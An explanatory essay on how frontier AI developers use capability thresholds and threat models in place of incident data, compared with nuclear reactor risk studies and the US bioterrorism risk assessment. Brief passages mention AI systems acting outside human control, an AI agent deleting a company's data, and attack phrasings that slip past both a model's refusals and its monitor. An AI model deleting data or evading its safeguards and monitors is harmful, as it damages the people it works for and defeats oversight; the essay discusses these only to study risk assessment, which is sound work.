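# Capability thresholds and threat models as substitutes for data in frontier AI risk assessment

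## What capability thresholds and threat models stand in for

Frontier AI risk assessment means judging how much severe harm the most capable general-purpose AI models could do, and which safeguards they need before their developers train them further or release them. Most of the work concerns cyberattacks, AI systems that act outside human control, and help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. In late 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published the first *frontier safety frameworks*, developers' policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. More than a dozen companies had one by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic and OpenAI.

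Most of these frameworks rest on two devices. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of model ability at which the developer must apply specified safeguards or make a specified decision, such as holding back a release. A *threat model* is a causal account of who or what could cause harm with a model, through which steps, and to whom. For instance, a developer might set a threshold at the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. The threat model behind it would describe the people likely to want such instructions, the materials and laboratory skill they would still need, and the population at risk if they succeeded. Assessors rely on both because they lack a long record of accidents like the one that aviation assessors start from.

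### Risk and the failure record

Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international guide to safety standards. It also cites an older definition by Kaplan and Garrick, in which a risk consists of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the combination of likelihood and severity.

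Other industries set numerical limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects several. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts the aviation figure to one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft-years.

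Engineers can't check a figure like that by watching one aircraft, so they count the failures of parts, which are frequent enough to count, and work out which failures would have to coincide to cause an accident. If, hypothetically, each of two independent pumps failed once in 1,000 flights and the aircraft crashed only when both failed, the crash rate would be one in a million flights. Engineers could estimate that rate without observing a crash. The Frontier Model Forum says that nuclear engineers often start from historical failure rates of components, while estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative and the few numbers usually come from consulting experts. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way of consulting specialists to get probability estimates.

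### Why the record is missing

Large-scale harms traceable to a frontier model are rare. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues found little data on realised harms directly linked to AI, and saw this as the main obstacle to checking risk models against reality. They allow a partial exception for biological attacks, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk, though a loose one, as calculated below.

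Smaller incidents are more common, and several public databases list them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent whatever drew public attention. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that an entry often confirms that an incident happened without identifying the AI tools or abilities involved. Portals that track software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution even where other sources confirm it. An analyst can therefore count these incidents without knowing how many a model made possible. Koessler and colleagues would like companies and regulators to collect near misses and small-scale harms as well. Older fields call some of these events *precursors*, meaning events that cause little or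 no harm but complete part of the path to a serious accident.

Even with better reporting, the data would soon be out of date because the models keep changing. Failure statistics for a pump remain useful for as long as factories make that pump, but frontier models last only months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gathers results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average and never finished the attack in 15 runs. Five months later, the company's Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 6 runs out of 10. Even a perfect record of what people did with Opus 4.5 would have been poor evidence about Mythos Preview.

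Attackers also adapt. A criminal group looks for weaknesses that defenders neglect and changes its methods when they block the old ones, whereas aviation rules deal mostly with unintentional failures such as metal fatigue. Jackson and colleagues add that AI can itself shift the balance between attack and defence, so last year's frequency of attacks may be the wrong starting point for next year's estimate even if the models did not change.

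A developer can test a model before anyone has misused it, but good tests are scarce. Ziosi and colleagues describe a significant shortage of high-quality, widely adopted assessments, and the Frontier Model Forum says that risks from autonomous AI behaviour lack established assessment frameworks. Existing tests also become less informative as models improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated, with higher rates among the older ones. Their sample covers general text benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous abilities, but those tests saturate too. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, because top scores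 had reached about 93%. When a model passes nearly every exercise, an assessor learns that it can do at least what the exercises require, but not how much more it can do.

Waiting for more data may not help either. To measure AI's contribution, an assessor needs a *baseline*, the level of risk or attacker ability without the AI system under assessment. *Uplift* is the increase over the baseline that a model gives a person or group attempting a task. Jackson and colleagues expect real-world baselines to become harder to observe as attackers use AI in their operations in ways outsiders cannot see. Assessors may then have to create an artificial baseline by recruiting participants and giving only some of them a model.

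Developers have another reason not to wait for a record. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which developers must start preparing for harms severe enough to damage humanity before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them.

### From a test score to a harm

The same paper describes the procedure used in place of the record. Analysts first work out plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with a model and identify the abilities that person would need from it. They build tests for those abilities, set a capability threshold at the level where misuse could occur, and tie the threshold to a measurable score. When a new model arrives, an assessor reasons in the opposite direction, making a series of inferences that data would normally support. The assessor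 infers an ability from the score, places that ability in a threat model, and uses the threat model to judge likelihood and severity.

Inferring a model's ability from its test score requires evidence that results on the test have predicted performance outside it, and there is little such evidence for dangerous abilities. Ziosi and colleagues list reasons why a score can be too low: testers may allow the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, and small changes in wording can shift the result. A developer can allow for this with a *safety margin*, a gap between the level at which it acts and the level it thinks is dangerous. How wide the margin should be depends on how wrong past tests have been, which is also poorly documented for dangerous abilities.

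To link a capability to a threat model, the assessor has to know whether the capability removes an obstacle that actually stops attackers. Case histories, especially of failed attempts, would settle this by showing where attackers got stuck. The user's skill also matters. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for leaving this unspecified. A threshold may, for example, mention automated attacks on well-defended targets without specifying whether the user is a novice or an expert. A developer that tests only with novices may underestimate what an expert could do.

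The last inference, from threat model to likelihood and severity, needs the most data. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one path of attack as a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

A *risk model* is a threat model whose steps include estimates of frequency, probability and harm. Analysts calculate the risk from each path with and without AI, then add up the differences. In an older field, the three estimates would come from crime surveys, insurance claims or accident reports. An *indicator* is a measurable quantity, such as a benchmark score, that is used to make one of the estimates. Touzet and colleagues describe test scores as "input parameters to a risk model, not the output."

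An assessor can skip most of this when a model plainly lacks an ability that every known path to harm requires, because it then hardly matters how many people would try or how much damage they would do. Shah and colleagues say that developers typically use dangerous-capability tests to make this argument. The argument works only while scores are low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. The developer of such a model can no longer argue from inability and has to argue about attackers, safeguards and consequences, where the evidence is weakest.

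The term "threat model" can mislead readers who know it from computer security, where it describes threats to a system. For example, an analyst studying a bank's payment system asks who might attack it, how they would get in, and what the bank and its customers would lose. In frontier AI work, as Ziosi and colleagues explain in a footnote, the term sometimes refers to the threats that an AI system poses to society. An AI company needs both kinds of analysis, since a thief who copies a model may later use it against others. Koessler and colleagues prefer "risk model" for the paths from AI to harm, partly because they worry that security vocabulary narrows attention to security risks. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling in which an adversary usually intends the harm. That description fits terrorists and criminals better than an AI system acting outside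 human control, so the definition at the start uses "who or what".

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes several alternatives to capability thresholds. A compute threshold limits the computation used in training. It is easy to measure, but it excludes small models with dangerous abilities and includes large harmless ones, so the Forum would use it at most as a first filter. Risk thresholds are the most directly connected to harm. Regulators can set them for aviation because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail; AI developers have less of both. Outcome-based thresholds are defined by an intolerable result and whether the model could uniquely enable a scenario leading to it. The Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise because they are more closely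 connected to harm than computation is and easier to measure than risk.

In practice, crossing a capability threshold often leads to a further assessment. The Forum's later survey distinguishes thresholds for abilities that could enable extreme harm from thresholds for acceptable deployment, which a developer applies after adding safeguards. A model can therefore cross the first kind of threshold and still be deployed if it meets the second.

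Koessler and colleagues think capability thresholds should be based on explicit limits on risk. Without such limits, it is unclear how much risk remains just below each threshold, and a company could unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Limits in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would reveal the difference. Setting them in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide after an unwelcome result that the risk was acceptable.

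Their main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low estimates, and uncertain inputs give them plenty of room to do it. Then there is the choice of the limit itself, which requires someone to weigh lives against benefits; Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate people to make it. Their recommendation is to keep capability thresholds as the main basis for decisions and use risk thresholds to help set them:

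1. Define a risk threshold.
2. Build risk models of the main paths to harm.
3. Use the models to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the threshold unless the developer adds safeguards.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that without AI, ten groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack and each has a 1% chance of success. That gives an average of 0.1 successes a year, or one a decade. If a regulator sets the limit at 0.2 successes a year and the harm per success stays the same, the capability threshold is the point at which a model would double the average number of successes. A model could do this by raising the number of attempts to twenty a year or the chance of success to 2%.

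The risk model shows which capability could cause this doubling, so testers can look for it. Suppose the attack has three steps, with success chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, each conditional on the steps before it. Multiplying these gives the original 1%. An AI model that raises the third chance from 10% to 20% doubles the total, but one that raises the first from 50% to 60% increases it only to 1.2%. The developer should therefore base its threshold and its best tests on the ability to help with the third step, and act somewhat before a model reaches that threshold to leave a safety margin.

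The threshold depends on the assumed ten attempts and 1%, and nobody knows the true value of either. If the true baseline were 40 attempts at 1%, the risk would be 0.4 a year, already twice the limit before any model appeared. If it were two attempts at 0.5%, the risk would be 0.01 a year, and a model could multiply it twentyfold before it reached the limit. The same regulator with the same limit would therefore arrive at very different capability thresholds.

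A few years without a successful attack would also be weak evidence that the rate is low. If successful attacks occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in ten years is about 37% when the true rate is 0.1 a year, and about 14% when it is 0.2. A decade without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 0.3 a year, a loose upper bound that is higher than the limit in the example. If a developer replaces a model after six months, the chance of seeing no successful attack in that time is about 95% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one.

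The choice of baseline is also a problem. Koessler and colleagues argue that where AI worsens an existing danger, the limit should usually apply to the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what other available tools and models already make possible, so the baseline moves each time a competitor releases something. In the example, three successive models might each add 0.04 successes a year. Each adds little, but the third takes the total from 0.18 to 0.22, past the limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". According to the Forum's 2025 survey, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes beyond the reach of existing tools, including other frontier models. A fixed baseline avoids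 the creep, but the Forum doubts that a developer could keep to one while competitors proceeded with weaker safeguards.

In 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to apply Koessler and colleagues' proposal to real thresholds. For cyberattacks, their one external anchor was an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They used their own illustrative assumptions for the division of that sum among types of attacker, the success probabilities and the effect of restricting access. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support any number. The lowest cyber threshold they propose applies when a model can complete the simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They use the risk model to explain why that ability matters, but they base the threshold on the test result and say it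 would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

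## Estimating reactor accidents without an accident record

American nuclear regulators had the same problem in the early 1970s. About 50 commercial power reactors were running in the United States by 1975, and none had suffered a core melt, in which the uranium fuel overheats and melts. Only a melt could release large amounts of radioactivity from a reactor, so the risk to the public depended mainly on how often one would happen. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the official estimate dated from 1957, when the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, relied on a poll of experts to estimate the probability of the worst accident it considered at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission conceded that nobody knew the exact value or ever would.

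Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a much larger attempt between 1972 and 1975, with 60 people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the older commission while the work was under way, published the result. The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of about one in 3,300.

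### What a clean record could show

The commercial plants had accumulated about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. This record bounds the melt rate only loosely, by the same reasoning as for successful attacks in the previous section. At a steady rate *r*, the chance of no melts in *n* reactor-years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A record of *n* reactor-years without a melt therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*.

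| Reactor-years without a melt | 95% upper bound, per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 200 (US commercial plants in 1975) | 1.5%, or 1 in 67 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 2,000 (adding military reactors) | 0.15%, or 1 in 667 |
| 60,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |

Supporting Rasmussen's figure from experience alone would have required 100 reactors to run for 600 years without a melt. His team did argue that the 2,000 years suggested a rate below one in 1,000. That claim is slightly stronger than the formula allows, and it assumes that experience with naval reactors is evidence about much larger civilian ones.

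The record also could not help anyone choose between competing estimates. The chance of 200 reactor-years without a core melt would be 99% if the true rate were one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and still 82% if it were one in 1,000. A country with 100 reactors would expect one core melt every two centuries at the lower rate and one every decade at the higher rate.

### Event trees and fault trees

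Rasmussen's team therefore estimated the rate by breaking the accident into events common enough to count. An *event tree* starts from something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Each route through the tree is an accident sequence. A *fault tree* works backward from the failure of one safety system to the failures that could cause it, then to the causes of those, until it reaches parts with failure statistics. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough to produce the failure, and analysts add their probabilities (a close approximation when the probabilities are small). An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and analysts multiply their probabilities if the causes are independent.

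The fault tree below follows an illustration in the study. The safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current for their controls. The alternating current can come from the grid or from diesel generators on site. The probabilities for the grid and the generators are invented.

```
Power to the safety systems fails: 0.002
  OR
  |-- direct current fails: 0.001
  |-- alternating current fails: 0.001
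        AND
        |-- grid fails: 0.02
        |-- diesel generators fail: 0.05
```

The 0.002 at the top then goes into an event tree. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and that the emergency cooling system, when it has power, fails once in 100 attempts.

| Power | Emergency cooling | Result | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| works (0.998) | works (0.99) | core survives | about 1 in 1,000 |
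| works (0.998) | fails (0.01) | core melts | about 1 in 100,000 |
| fails (0.002) | cannot run | core melts | 1 in 500,000 |

The two melt sequences add up to about 1.2 melts per 100,000 reactor-years, or one per 83,000. This estimate depends on observations of pipes, pumps and generators, and on an event tree that includes every branch that matters.

The real trees were far bigger. Those for the Surry station in Virginia, one of the two plants analysed, began with about 130,000 potential sequences, most of which the analysts could discard as physically impossible or too improbable to affect the total. Nuclear plants had not run long enough to supply failure rates for most components, so the team borrowed rates from coal and oil plants and the chemical industry, and gave many of them uncertainty ranges whose top was 10 or 100 times the bottom. A computer then repeatedly drew random values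 from the ranges to find how uncertain the combined result was. In the two cases where plants had enough operating experience to check a whole system, prediction and observation agreed within a factor of about two.

The sequences most likely to cause a melt began with small leaks or with *transients*, disturbances such as a loss of outside power that require the reactor to shut down. Large pipe breaks were about a tenth as likely to cause a melt, which surprised people who had concentrated on these breaks, the most dramatic failure. The overall melt rate was 50 times the often-quoted figure of one in a million.

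Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate is valid only if the failures are independent. If the storm that cuts the grid also floods the diesels half the time, alternating current in the example fails with probability 0.01 instead of 0.001, and the melt frequency rises by about three-quarters. Engineers call failures that share a cause *common-cause failures*. One such case occurred at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, when a cable fire disabled several safety systems together and the operators had to improvise to keep the core cool.

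### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed an outside group of the study's critics and defenders, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group endorsed the trees as the best available tool and recommended that the NRC use them more. The group could not tell whether the melt estimate was too high or too low. It was certain that the estimate's error range was too narrow, though it could not say by how much.

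The reviewers' harshest criticism was of a common-cause calculation. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," they wrote. A boiling-water reactor shuts down by inserting control rods, and Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods failed independently, three would fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in 100 came from something that disabled every rod, three would fail together once in a million. The team took these figures as bounds and used their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, 500 times higher, and the data gave no reason to prefer either.

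They preferred to start from an actual failure. A test at an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the rapid shutdown system inoperable, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. The chance that the system is inoperable when needed is therefore about 6 in 100,000, four to five times the study's estimate.

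Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement in principle. They pointed out that racetrack odds are also opinions, and that these match the results remarkably well over the long run because the people who form them have so much experience of races. They wanted extra caution where experts had no experience at all, such as in estimating how likely a reactor's pressure vessel is to burst. Where data were too thin for a single number, they advised analysts to give bounds, or simply to map the accident sequences and state the limits of their knowledge.

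The group disagreed about whether the trees were complete. No one had found a new sequence since 1975 that would double the estimated risk, and some members concluded that any missing sequences would probably raise the estimate by no more than a small multiple. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the melt rate was far below the 3/*n* bound set by experience.

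The public knew the study mostly through its executive summary, which gave 100 reactors and meteorites the same chance of killing 1,000 people, about one in a million per year. An NRC history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), acknowledges that the summary presented such figures with more confidence than the limited data justified. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the NRC as stating that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's number for the overall risk.

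Even defenders of the study accepted part of the criticism. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, from the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but also concluded that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. Defenders and critics disagreed about whether the study had overstated or understated the risk, but both thought it was overconfident in its estimates.

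### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, about two months after the Commission's statement, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours while a control room light made it look closed. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because a misleading instrument reading suggested that the system had plenty of water. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped.

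The Three Mile Island accident began as a transient, became a small leak and then, through human error, led to a core melt. Rasmussen's team had identified transients, small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The accident also fitted the study's finding that most melts would do little harm outside the plant. A regulator who had used the study's event and fault trees to set priorities, and ignored its overall risk estimate, would have focused on roughly the right problems.

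The accident gave weaker evidence about the study's estimate of how often cores melt. American commercial reactors had accumulated roughly 400 reactor-years by then. Over that period, the study's central estimate implied a 2% chance of at least one melt, and its upper bound implied 11%. One melt in 400 reactor-years gives a 95% confidence interval from about one in 16,000 to one in 70 per reactor-year. The central estimate lies just outside that interval and the upper bound well inside it. The calculation is a little unfair to the study, because it ends the period just after an accident and counts a half-melted core as a melt, whereas the study's trees allowed only for a complete melt or none. Still, a reader of the study in 1975 should have regarded a melt within a few years as unlikely but quite possible, and the executive summary did not encourage that reading.

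The accident also exposed a gap in the trees, which allowed for operators who failed to do something necessary but mostly left out operators who misread a situation and switched off working equipment. Operators had already made this kind of mistake in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a similar reactor, when they cut back emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open. That reactor was running at low power, and the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in time.

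### Eliciting and weighting expert judgement

Analysts could not use more pump data to answer some of the remaining questions, such as how much pressure a containment building would withstand before failing. The NRC addressed these questions in NUREG-1150, a new five-plant study that updated and extended the 1975 work. Critics faulted the 1987 first draft for using expert opinion informally, and the analysts redesigned the procedure. The NRC published a second draft in April 1989, commissioned a peer review of it, and released the final version in 1990.

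In the redesigned procedure, the analysts chose the questions that most affected the result and recruited panels of experts from laboratories, universities, industry and consulting firms. They trained the experts to express uncertainty and taught them about the common tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. The experts studied the same background material, discussed the evidence, and then gave their probabilities separately, with reasons. The analysts averaged the answers with equal weights. Outsiders could now see where judgement entered the calculation and how much the experts disagreed, which Lewis and colleagues had found nearly impossible with WASH-1400.

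Equal weighting gives an overconfident expert as much influence as a well-calibrated one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s and early 1990s that tests experts before weighting them. Each expert answers a set of *calibration questions*. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives three values: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value.

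The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If the true values for 20 questions fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the expert's four intervals, the usual approximation gives a score of 0.62. If they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, so that half lie outside ranges meant to hold 90% of them, the score is about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise score well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product is the expert's weight, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get zero weight. Calibration scores vary by factors of thousands and information scores usually by much less, so narrow ranges cannot make up for poor calibration.

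The method assumes that accuracy on the calibration questions predicts accuracy on the questions nobody can check. Statisticians have disputed how much the method improves on a plain average outside the calibration set. It is most convincing when the two sets of questions are alike, but few checkable questions resemble those about an event that has never happened.

### Counting near misses

Lewis and colleagues had also asked the NRC to analyse precursors, or near misses. An inquiry into Three Mile Island then called for systematic study of operating experience across the industry, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Federal rules require plant operators to report certain events. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), in recent years contractors have reviewed about 100 to 200 of these reports annually and screened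 out around 85% of them, and analysts have examined the rest using a risk model of the plant concerned.

The analysts enter what happened into the model and calculate how likely a melt was from that point. In the worked example, a pipe break is the first step of the accident, so if a pipe really broke, the chance that the remaining steps would follow is 1.2%. The programme classifies any event with at least a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a melt as a significant precursor and reports it to Congress.

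If nothing broke but the diesel generators were out of order, the analyst sets their failure probability to 1. In the example the melt frequency then rises from 1.2 to 3.1 in 100,000 per year. Had the fault lasted 96 days, the added probability would be about 5 in a million, above the programme's threshold of one in a million for a precursor. Such faults are common: the NRC's list for 2024 includes a generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania that was inoperable for 96 days. (Real plants have several generators, so losing one matters less than in the example.)

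Adding the probabilities from many events and dividing by the reactor-years in which they occurred gives a rough estimate of the melt rate. Ten events, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a melt, over 100 reactor-years would suggest one melt in 10,000 reactor-years. This method provides new information every year even though melts are rare, and a rise in the number of precursors can alert a regulator before an accident. But the estimate depends on the trees. A near miss may look harmless if its path is missing from them, although the screening rules let reviewers forward for analysis any event that they judge, from experience, could have damaged a core.

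### What carries over to AI

Reactor analysts had fixed designs, component failures frequent enough to count, and no adversary in the model. Even so, their results did not transfer easily between plants. Rasmussen's team applied its results for two plants to 100, and Lewis and colleagues objected that many reactors lacked an automatic pump trip that made a melt ten times less likely in one type of accident. Successive AI models differ from each other more than those reactors did, as the simulated network attacks in the previous section showed.

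Of the reactor methods, event trees lose the least when applied to AI. An analyst can draw the steps from a model's output to a harm without knowing any of the probabilities, and the advice to map sequences and give only bounds suits a field with little data. The tree can still show which steps many paths share, and so where a safeguard or a capability test would help most. The threat models behind capability thresholds already describe such sequences in words.

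Fault-tree arithmetic transfers less well to AI models, because they have no parts with known failure rates, but the concern about common causes of failure applies directly. Suppose a developer relies on a model's trained refusals and on a separate monitor that screens its answers, and each misses one harmful request in 100. If the failures were independent, one harmful request in 10,000 would get past both. But if the developer trained both on similar examples, a new phrasing might defeat both, and the actual rate could be close to one in 100. Reactor engineers could look for shared weaknesses by tracing cables and maintenance schedules. Nobody has an equivalent way to trace the weaknesses two neural networks share, and attackers search for phrasings that defeat both.

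The 3/*n* bound works wherever testers can repeat a trial. If 300 attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. The bound does not apply to other kinds of attempt or to the next model.

Expert elicitation needs neither fixed designs nor failure rates, and researchers already use it to estimate AI's effect on cyberattacks. But AI doesn't provide a steady supply of results for checking experts' estimates, as horse racing does. Calibration questions about next quarter's benchmark scores are easy to write, but experts who answer them well may not be good at predicting what criminals will do.

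Precursor analysis could suit accidents with AI agents. If an agent deletes a company's data and staff restore it from a backup, an analyst can ask how likely the backup was to fail. To do this across an industry, analysts would need mandatory incident reports from companies and a risk model to put each event into. Deliberate attacks are harder to analyse this way, because attackers hide their failures and learn from them. The NRC leaves security-related reports out of its precursor programme. The NRC's 1975 study could not fully cover sabotage, because it found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would attempt it. Three decades later, the US government tried to make that kind of estimate for bioterrorism.

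## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and its critics

In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered that the biological weapons threat be assessed every two years to guide government spending on defences. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* in 2006. The classified study ranked 28 biological agents by the average number of deaths its analysts expected from terrorist attacks with each. The analysts had few real attacks to learn from. The best-known American case, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, whereas a typical attack in the study would kill tens of thousands.

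DHS's contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, borrowed its method from the reactor studies. Battelle's slides, which DHS (2008) later released, describe the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism as "in general straightforward". Critics thought it was a mistake to treat a terrorist's decision like a pump failure.

### From an attacker's choice to casualties

The event tree had 17 stages. It started with how often each of four types of group, from international organisations to lone individuals, would begin working towards an attack. It then branched according to the target and agent they chose, how they obtained, prepared and transported the agent, whether the authorities stopped them at any of four points, and whether anyone detected the release. Separate models estimated the deaths at the end of each route. For one agent, about 870,000 of the routes that got past the authorities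 had a probability above zero. A typical route had a probability of around one in ten billion, so the risk figure was the sum of many very small products.

Battelle used historical data and intelligence to estimate how often groups would begin an attack. It relied on expert judgement for most of the other probabilities. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, later reviewed the study and reported that most of the experts worked for Battelle. Battelle first asked them conditional questions, such as how likely option B was if the terrorists had rejected option A. The experts found these hard to answer, so they instead spread their probabilities across all the options at once, and Battelle converted the answers.

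For the choice of agent, intelligence analysts gave a rough ranking, based mainly on how familiar terrorists were with each one. Battelle combined this with its own score for the agent's properties:

selection probability = (analysts' score)^0.6 × (Battelle's score)^0.4

If the analysts' score were 0.1 and Battelle's 0.01, the formula would give about 0.04. Swapping the exponents would give about 0.025. No attack data existed to show which weighting was better.

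Each probability had a range, and a computer drew 500 sets of values from these ranges, much as in the 1975 reactor study. The analysts then divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28 agents, so the average risks added up to 1.

### *A Call for Change*

DHS had asked for an outside review of the method, and the National Research Council published the review in September 2008 as *A Call for Change*. Gregory Parnell, a specialist in decision analysis, chaired the panel, which advised against using the assessment for any decision until DHS had corrected its faults.

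The panel's main objection was that the analysts had treated terrorists' choices as random events. In the assessment, a discovery could completely change the estimated deaths from an agent without changing the probability that terrorists would choose it. The panel thought the probability of each choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

The choice of agent also strongly affected the results. Three agents together accounted for about 80% of the probability of selection, a figure that was not in the executive summary.

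The panel also called the assessment needlessly complex, arguing that the ranges around the probabilities made no difference to the calculated risk. If an expert thinks a step is equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% chance of success, the overall chance is 20%, the same as if the expert had answered 20%. DHS (2008) replied that the ranges showed leaders how uncertain the ranking was, and that without them readers would have assumed a list from 1 to 28 was sound.

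DHS had a good reason to keep the ranges, and averages can also mislead when the errors at different steps are related. Suppose an attack has two steps. Each has a 10% chance of success if the terrorists are unskilled and a 30% chance if they are skilled, and the expert considers both skill levels equally likely. The chance of completing both steps is then the average of 1% and 9%, or 5%. Multiplying the average chances for the two steps, 20% each, gives only 4%. Battelle drew its values for different steps independently, so its calculation left out this effect too.

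The National Research Council panel also found false precision in the disease models, including a smallpox model that accounted for every possible route of transmission but relied on many uncertain inputs. DHS answered that the panel had reviewed a model proposed for 2008. In 2006, DHS had used models of this type only for the six contagious agents.

The panel also considered the results hard to use for decisions, because the analysts had divided each agent's risk by a total that the report left out. If cheap detectors and a better emergency response cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the panel noted, none of the reported figures would change. An official could use the ranking to help decide which vaccine to buy first, but not how much to spend on vaccines. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, complained that the assessment did not show how bioterrorism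 compared with other threats. DHS replied that its customers in the White House had wanted relative risk, and that one of them had told the panel he found the ranking useful. It also said that it could easily remove the division.

Dividing by the total also concealed a mistake in the formula for the average number of attacks a group would carry out before the authorities stopped it. If the group has a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, the correct average is 10. The original formula gave 1.25, and Battelle's first correction gave 91. DHS acknowledged the error but said it did not affect the relative results, which would mean that nobody could have discovered it from them.

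### Protecting one of two targets

The panel wanted DHS to keep event trees for matters of chance and to model terrorists' choices as decisions. It suggested three ways to do this:

- In a decision tree, the attacker takes whichever branch leads to the greatest expected damage.
- In a defender-attacker-defender model, the government first invests in defences that the attacker can see. The attacker then picks the most damaging attack that remains, and the government limits the damage with whatever it has bought.
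- In a game-theory model, analysts draw many random estimates of the damage from each attack and count how often each choice turns out best.

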